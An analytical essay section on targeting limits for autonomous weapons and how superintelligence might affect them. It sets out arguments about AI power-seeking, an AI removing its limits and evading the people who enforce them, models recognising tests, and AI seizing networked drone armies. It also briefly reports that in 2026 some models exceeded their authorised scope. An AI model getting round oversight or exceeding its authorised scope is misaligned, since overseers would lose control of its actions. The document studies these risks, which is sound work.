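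"Any lawful use" also relies heavily on the law. The American rules specific to autonomous weapons are mainly a department policy, which the department is now rewriting, and the United States has resisted binding international rules that would go further. The customer therefore largely writes its own limits under such a contract. OpenAI says companies should help inform these decisions, "not make them alone", and it backs legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI. A law passed by Congress would meet the objection that nobody elected the companies, and it would apply to every supplier, so no developer could win a contract by accepting weaker terms. Congress could still repeal the law in a war, but only after a public vote, whereas the department can change its policy on its own.

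## What superintelligence would change

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so claims about how one would affect targeting limits rest mostly on reasoning and a little on evidence from much weaker models.

Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive differ by decades. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a January essay in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that AI might be "more capable than everyone" in one to two years. He thought it could take no more than a few years if exponential progress continued, which he called uncertain. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, reported even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The same team's survey a year earlier had put the date at 2060, so these forecasts can shift by more than a decade in a year. Both surveys' forecasts are for machines that outperform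 people, which is a lower bar than far exceeding the best of them, as superintelligence would.

Some people conclude that superintelligence would make targeting limits easy to keep, others that it would make them impossible to guarantee, and others that it would make them irrelevant.

### Limits that become easy to keep

The optimistic argument extends the progress that AI has already made in recognition and judgement:

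1. Weapons break their limits mostly because they mistake one thing for another, misjudge doubtful cases or lack information.
2. A superintelligence would see and reason better than any soldier.
3. It might also win without killing, so a limit on killing would cost its side little.
4. An army that had one could therefore accept strict limits and keep them.

The second premise is plausible for many of the hard cases described earlier. For example, a superintelligence could combine camera images, phone signals and the bus company's timetable to find out whether a bus still carried soldiers. It could also design a better sensor if existing ones weren't good enough.

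As for the third premise, a superintelligence might shut down air defences through their own computer networks, or find a settlement that both governments preferred to fighting. In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger consider it likely that an AI with sufficiently advanced technology could dominate the world without killing anyone. In the two-state model, easy, bloodless victories would reduce what a state gains by dropping a targeting limit.

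The main objection is that being able to tell civilians from soldiers doesn't make a system, or its owner, willing to spare the civilians. The same ability could be used to target them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal.

Some targeting questions would also remain unresolved. A conscript in a cellar may not yet have decided whether to surrender, so there would be no decision for even a perfect observer to discover. Intelligence alone doesn't settle how many civilian deaths are acceptable to destroy a bridge, because that is a choice. An enemy with comparable AI would also try to hide information. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a possible "fog of war machine" that generates elaborate deceptions to mask a state's intentions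 or capabilities. If both sides had one, commanders might be no better informed than they are today.

Winning without killing also seems to require a very large lead. Turchin and Denkenberger expect more violence when the difference in power is small. They add that an AI early in its development would be short of time, and would probably prefer simple, brutal plans because these take less computation. Even a victory without direct killing may cause deaths, since cutting a city's electricity can kill hospital patients. The argument is therefore strongest for an army that already wants to keep its limits and is far ahead of its enemy.

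### Limits that nobody can guarantee

The pessimistic argument starts from Bostrom's account of instrumental goals, which are things an agent pursues as a means to something else. He argues that a few of them would help with almost any final goal. Turchin and Denkenberger summarise his list:

- self-preservation
- goal-content integrity, which means keeping its goals from being changed
- cognitive enhancement, or becoming more intelligent
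- better technology
- more resources

An AI told to defend an island and an AI told to cure malaria have little in common, but both would do better with more computers and with nobody able to switch them off. Applied to targeting limits, the argument runs as follows:

1. People could not check a superintelligence's reasoning, so they would have to rely on its goals being the right ones.
2. Whatever its goal in a war, a targeting limit rules out some ways of reaching it.
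3. If it pursues the goal hard enough, it therefore has a reason to remove the limit, and to get around the people and devices that enforce it.
4. A system much more intelligent than its supervisors would probably succeed.

The first premise is too strong for some limits. A simple device can check that a drone stays east of a river without understanding the drone's strategy, just as a beginner can check that a chess champion's moves are legal without knowing their purpose. The premise is much more convincing for limits that require judgement. If a superintelligence claims that destroying a bridge would justify 30 civilian deaths because it would shorten the war by a month, its supervisors may have no way to test that claim.

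Turchin and Denkenberger take the third premise further. They argue that an AI will need power over its rivals if its goals cover the whole Earth or have no bounds in space or time. Those rivals could include its owners, governments, other teams building AI, and those teams' AIs. They conclude that the AI will militarise, which they define as creating instruments that can kill opponents or change their will without negotiation. This definition includes hacking as well as missiles. They think even a benevolent AI would militarise, because to protect everybody it must be able to reach everybody and defeat whatever threatens them. It might then decide to sacrifice some lives for a very large expected good.

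They argue that the pressure depends partly on how close the rivals are. They calculate that if 1,000 teams were due to succeed at random times within one year, the first two would typically finish about eight hours apart, compared with about a month for ten teams. They acknowledge that most real teams are working on narrower AI. But an AI that expects a rival within hours has far more reason to act at once, with whatever weapons it can get, than one with a month's lead.

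The best objection to this argument is that it assumes a misaligned system, or at least one whose goal leaves out the limit. If a system's goal is to destroy the enemy's radars without attacking anything else, removing the limit doesn't help it achieve that goal. Goal-content integrity would then favour the limit, because the system would resist attempts to delete it. An aligned superintelligence could also help enforce limits on other weapons. It could search a target profile for loopholes, attack the checking software to find its weaknesses before an enemy did, and look for staged videos among an army's records of its strikes.

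An AI may also have a reason to remove a limit and still not remove it. An AI that maps a minefield might gain slightly from more computers, but not enough to make a fight with its owners worthwhile. A task with a definite end, such as destroying six named radars, gives an AI much weaker reasons to seek power than an order to win the war whatever the consequences. Turchin and Denkenberger would answer that an AI with modest goals will lose to one with more ambitious goals. That may be true if nobody stops the second AI, but the danger then depends on competition between AIs as well as on intelligence.

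Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, objects to inferring an AI's behaviour directly from its incentives. He takes the risk seriously but thinks predictions of inevitable disaster assume an AI that consistently pursues a single narrow goal. He writes that Anthropic's researchers have found their models to be much more psychologically complex.

Readers debated this under a copy of the essay on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss advanced AI. One replied that even if a company builds a powerful AI that doesn't seek power, someone else can build an even more powerful one that does. Another said that a programming model might recognise that taking over the world would improve its chances of finishing a program, but could still just write the program because training had shaped it to respond to such requests by thinking about code.

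They disagree mostly about whether a superintelligence would act from trained habits or work out from scratch what best served its goal. Current models seem to do some of both. In 2026, some models went beyond what they were authorised to do when a task was very hard, although nobody had given them an unlimited goal. Newer models did this less in some tests and more in others.

None of this shows that a superintelligence would break its targeting limits, but a guarantee that it would keep them is harder to defend. Tests reveal little about a model that recognises them, and a superintelligence would presumably recognise nearly all of them. If it recognised 99.9%, only about three of 3,000 trials without a failure would be informative, too few to rule out even frequent failures. People would need to understand the system's goals in some other way, such as by examining its internal activity.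 Amodei is optimistic about that research, but he too says there is no way to be sure that a model's training will hold up in new situations.

### Limits in the wrong machine

A third group thinks both arguments are wrong to focus on the weapon itself, because a superintelligence need not be inside one. It might plan the campaign, invent new weapons, or run operations that involve no weapon in the ordinary sense, and a rule built into one drone would not restrict it.

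Turchin and Denkenberger place autonomous weapons on the lowest layer of military AI. The other functions they list are strategic planning, control of all of a country's forces, nuclear warning and retaliation, the development of new weapons, and cyberattack.

Suppose 10,000 drones are permitted to attack only armoured vehicles, and none attacks anything else. The planning system uses them to destroy the tanks guarding a city's only supply road, and then to keep every relief column away until the inhabitants starve. Starving civilians as a method of warfare is unlawful, but the limit doesn't prevent it because it restricts only what each drone may attack, not what the planning system uses the drones to achieve.

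A guest interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez also expects command and control to change more dramatically than the drones themselves. Swarms could coordinate faster and on a larger scale than people can.

The argument may apply to cyberattack even without superintelligence. MINT Lab's *AI in War and by the Military* summarises a 2025 paper by Dubber and Lazar, who consider the most urgent military threat from AI to be agents that plan and carry out whole cyber operations. Such agents can copy themselves, spread their computing over many machines and back up their data. A drone limited to two attacks disarms after the second, but an agent with the same limit could make a thousand copies of itself, each allowed two attacks of its own.

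New inventions create a similar gap. Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all military innovation, such as sensors that reveal hidden nuclear submarines. The capability-based definition adopted in Geneva would cover new autonomous weapons, but not an AI that only designs them or advises a general to use them.

The weapons an AI can take over affect how much harm it can do quickly. If an army has ten million armed drones on one network, an AI that takes over the network can use them the same day. Without the drones, it would need to acquire factories, explosives and transport, and people might notice.

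Money wouldn't be much of an obstacle. The Future of Life Institute's *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* estimates that small killer drones could soon cost $100 each. If half of them failed, and delivery doubled the cost, each death would cost $400 and 100,000 deaths would cost $40 million. Building the 200,000 drones needed would still take time.

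Kyle Bogosian argues in *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons* (2017) that precautions of this kind would hardly matter, because a very advanced AI could also use manipulation, hacking or biotechnology, or build its own robots. A common argument on LessWrong is that an AI people can eventually stop was never able to wipe out humanity, while one they can't stop will get weapons whether or not armies have built them, so existing weapons affect only smaller disasters.

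Those smaller disasters could kill millions of people. The argument also assumes that the weapons an AI starts with don't affect whether people can stop it. People might catch an AI while it was still setting up a drone factory, but fail to stop the same AI if an army had already built the drones and connected them. This objection gets weaker the more capable the AI is compared with people. It is also a reason to prefer limits on how many weapons share a network, and switches that a person has to operate by hand, over better target profiles, because an AI that has taken over the network can probably rewrite the profiles.

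### Weapons limits as practice

Limits on today's weapons might still help if negotiating them taught governments how to handle something more dangerous. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, calls governing autonomous weapons a "dry-run" for governing artificial general intelligence, a broadly capable AI that might lead to superintelligence. In both cases, rivals are tempted to race, governments keep secrets, and nobody can fully predict how the systems will behave. As the systems improve, the danger shifts from their incompetence to their competence.

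The Institute adds that bodies working on civilian AI usually leave out military questions to make agreement easier, so governments get no practice at the disputes that matter most in a race. It thought success would be easiest with autonomous weapons, because the public disliked them and no strong interest group was pushing for them.

That description no longer fits. Armies have started to rely on drones with some autonomy, companies sell them, and the Geneva talks have produced no mandate to negotiate a treaty. If this was the easiest case, the result is discouraging for the harder one.

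States have still learned how one or two governments can weaken a text when every decision needs consensus, and how difficult it is to inspect a limit that exists only in software. Limits on superintelligence might be easier to inspect, at least for a while. A LessWrong reader discussing Amodei's essay pointed out that making chips seems much harder to hide than what people do with them. Inspectors who can't read a drone's code might still be able to count chips and find large data centres.

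Bogosian argues that advanced AI will have so many uses that keeping it out of weapons would barely slow a race, and that arms control seems to work only for weapons that aren't vital to national security. He also thinks armies would be a good place to make AI safe, because people will demand the most safety and reliability from machines meant to kill, and other industries could adopt what the armies learned. He had served in a field artillery unit, and he disclosed that he had just begun work on a research proposal for the US Army.

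The events of 2026 don't much support this last claim. States deleted a requirement of predictability and reliability from the Geneva report, and the Pentagon excluded a supplier that had called its own models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. A reader of Bogosian's post also objected that the more AI matters to armies, the harder it becomes for states to share information about it and coordinate. Bogosian replied with a model by Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong in which uncertainty about rivals' progress makes a race safer, roughly because a team that knows it is just behind has a strong reason to neglect safety. That may be right, but secrecy also makes it harder to verify an agreement not to race.

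The two sides also disagree about whether the weapons would increase or reduce deaths. Assuming that half of those killed in wars are civilians, Bogosian calculated that robots would raise total deaths in war only if governments considered the difference between losing soldiers and losing machines to be more than a third of the total cost of war.

The Institute compares the soldiers saved with the risk of nuclear war. Let N be the number of soldiers' lives that machines save, M the number of deaths in a nuclear war, and Δ the amount by which autonomous weapons raise its probability. The machines save lives overall only if ΔM is smaller than N, which means:

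Δ < N/M

If N is 50,000 and M is one billion, Δ must be below 1 in 20,000, so even a small increase in the risk of nuclear war could outweigh the soldiers saved. Nobody can measure so small a change, and the formula doesn't show whether autonomous weapons raise or lower the risk. Bogosian suggests that crises could be easier to settle when only machines have been lost, because one country can compensate another for machines but not for dead soldiers. However, the Institute worries that machines could react to each other too fast for people to intervene, which is a good reason to fear that autonomous weapons raise the risk.

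The Institute's main claim in the dry-run argument is about cooperation between governments. The usual LessWrong reply is that a weapons ban solves no alignment problem, because a treaty that keeps human faces out of target profiles doesn't help anyone make a superintelligence pursue what its designers intended, and that campaigning for one takes time people could spend on alignment. This is correct about the ban itself but doesn't address the claim about cooperation.

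Engineering a model to stay within its authorised scope when its task turns out to be impossible is a small alignment problem. The result is clear because testers can check whether the model attacked anything forbidden. Work on this problem could help with more capable systems, though nobody knows how much of it would carry over to a system that recognises every test.

### Whose orders a perfect weapon obeys

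Suppose engineers solved all of these problems and built a weapon that never misidentified anyone and never left its authorised scope. A ruler could then give it the names and faces of 4,000 journalists, trade unionists and opposition politicians, and it would kill those people and nobody else.

Amodei's essay treats the loss of human restraint on autocrats as one of the main dangers of powerful AI. Autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and people often have limits to how inhumane they will be. Machines need not have such limits. He particularly fears having too few "fingers on the button", so that one person or a small group could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

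Anthropic's CEO names four tools of repression: autonomous swarms, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and strategic advice from AI (The Decoder, *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*). The swarms he imagines could contain millions or billions of armed drones (UIC Law Library, *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence*).

Suppose an order to fire on a demonstration has to pass through 200 people, and each has a 5% chance of warning the crowd. If they act independently, the chance that nobody warns the crowd is 0.95 to the power of 200, or about 1 in 28,500. If five people can operate the drones, that chance is 77%. Real people don't act independently, and rulers choose loyal units for this work. Armies have also carried out many massacres without anyone stopping them. The need for human cooperation is therefore an unreliable protection,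 but a drone army could remove that protection almost completely.

The Future of Life Institute argues that weapons precise enough to pick out particular people are more likely to be used than other weapons of mass destruction, because they leave the territory undamaged and ease the attackers' moral qualms. An attacker could select victims by ethnic group, by clothing, or by matching faces with pictures from the internet.

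The Geneva report is now limited to the law of war, so it doesn't cover a government that kills its opponents in peacetime. The Red Cross's proposed ban on target profiles that represent people would forbid weapons that use those profiles in war, however accurate they were, and would make it harder for a government to acquire them openly. The danger that a government would use these weapons on its opponents is a reason for the ban that doesn't depend on the dignity argument, and it gets stronger as the weapons get better at recognizing people.

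A sufficiently intelligent weapon might refuse an order that seemed unlawful. Bogosian expects a machine that can reason about military rules as well as a soldier to be just as sceptical of such orders. The Future of Life Institute sees a dilemma, because a weapon that can disobey its commander is harder to control, but one that can't removes an existing barrier to atrocities.

Designers could reduce the dilemma by permitting the weapon to refuse an order to attack, but not to start an attack itself. A drone could then refuse to fire on demonstrators without being permitted to choose its own wars. Refusals can still lead to deaths, for example if an air-defence system does not shoot down a missile, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that armies will resist buying weapons that may refuse orders. A ruler who controlled the training could also remove the refusals before using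 the weapon.

Solving alignment would not remove this danger, because a system aligned with the ruler does what the ruler wants. Turchin and Denkenberger think such a system might well come first, because an AI that cooperates with its owners doesn't have to spend effort escaping from them and so can develop faster than one that rebels. They also expect the people most willing to launch a risky and powerful AI to be unusually ambitious and tolerant of risk. Both claims are speculative, but the first seems reasonable. If it is right, the owner's aims would matter at least as much as the machine's.

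Amodei therefore relies mainly on institutions. He suggests that branches of government other than the executive might oversee autonomous weapons, and that some offensive uses of them should count as crimes against humanity. He also suggests that companies could publicly promise not to privately build or stockpile military hardware. He wants democracies to use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

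That last rule is hard to apply to autonomous weapons, as he admits, because democracies could also use them legitimately to defend themselves. A new government can turn a drone army built to repel an invasion against the country's own citizens by giving the drones a new list of targets, without retraining them.

### Deterrence between states

Another way to prevent such concentrated power is to stop any one state from getting a superintelligence first. Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose doing this by threat. Schmidt, whose company makes the Bumblebee drone, has a commercial interest in military AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It works roughly as follows:

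1. A state that races to superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it succeeds or fails. If it succeeds, it could dominate them, and if it loses control of the system, everybody is in danger.
2. The rivals can see this coming, and they have ways to interfere. They could secretly degrade the training of the AI, attack the project's computers, or bomb its data centres.
3. Each state knows that the others would do this, so none of them makes an open attempt.

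*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that the leading AI powers already deter one another from seeking AI dominance, because each could sabotage a rival's project. To keep this deterrence stable, it recommends that states make clear which actions would bring which response, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. The scheme does not restrict autonomous weapons, and the paper calls AI-enabled weapons increasingly essential to military strength.

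Their argument does explain why targeting limits might fail at the worst time. In the two-state model, fear of reprisal can keep a state from dropping a limit, but a state with sole control of a superintelligence might have no reprisal to fear. Even nuclear weapons might not deter it. Amodei thinks powerful AI could perhaps find nuclear submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches. If so, deterrence has to work before anyone builds the system.

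*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes deterrence as promising but with several weaknesses. Sabotage could escalate into war, and it would probably only slow AI development. If projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

A calculation by one of the LessWrong readers gives an idea of how much slowing might achieve. He used estimates by the research group Epoch AI that better methods make computing about three times as effective each year, while developers also use four to five times as much of it. Taking 4.5, the two together multiply effective computing by 13.5 a year. If rivals could freeze the amount of computing but not the methods, progress that would have taken T years would take:

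T × ln(13.5)/ln(3), or about 2.4T

A superintelligence five years away would then take about twelve years to arrive. The delay would be longer if researchers need more computing power to find better methods, and shorter if AI speeds up the research. Twelve years might be enough to learn much more about alignment, or to negotiate an agreement, but the threat of sabotage would have to remain credible throughout.

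Turchin and Denkenberger warn that a state falling behind in the race to superintelligence might attack before it lost the chance, and might even use nuclear weapons. The most likely targets are data centres, many of which also hold hospital records and process bank payments. A data centre is not a military objective by nature, so under the Red Cross's proposal an autonomous weapon could not attack it. A person would have to select the target and take responsibility for a strike that might start a war between nuclear powers.
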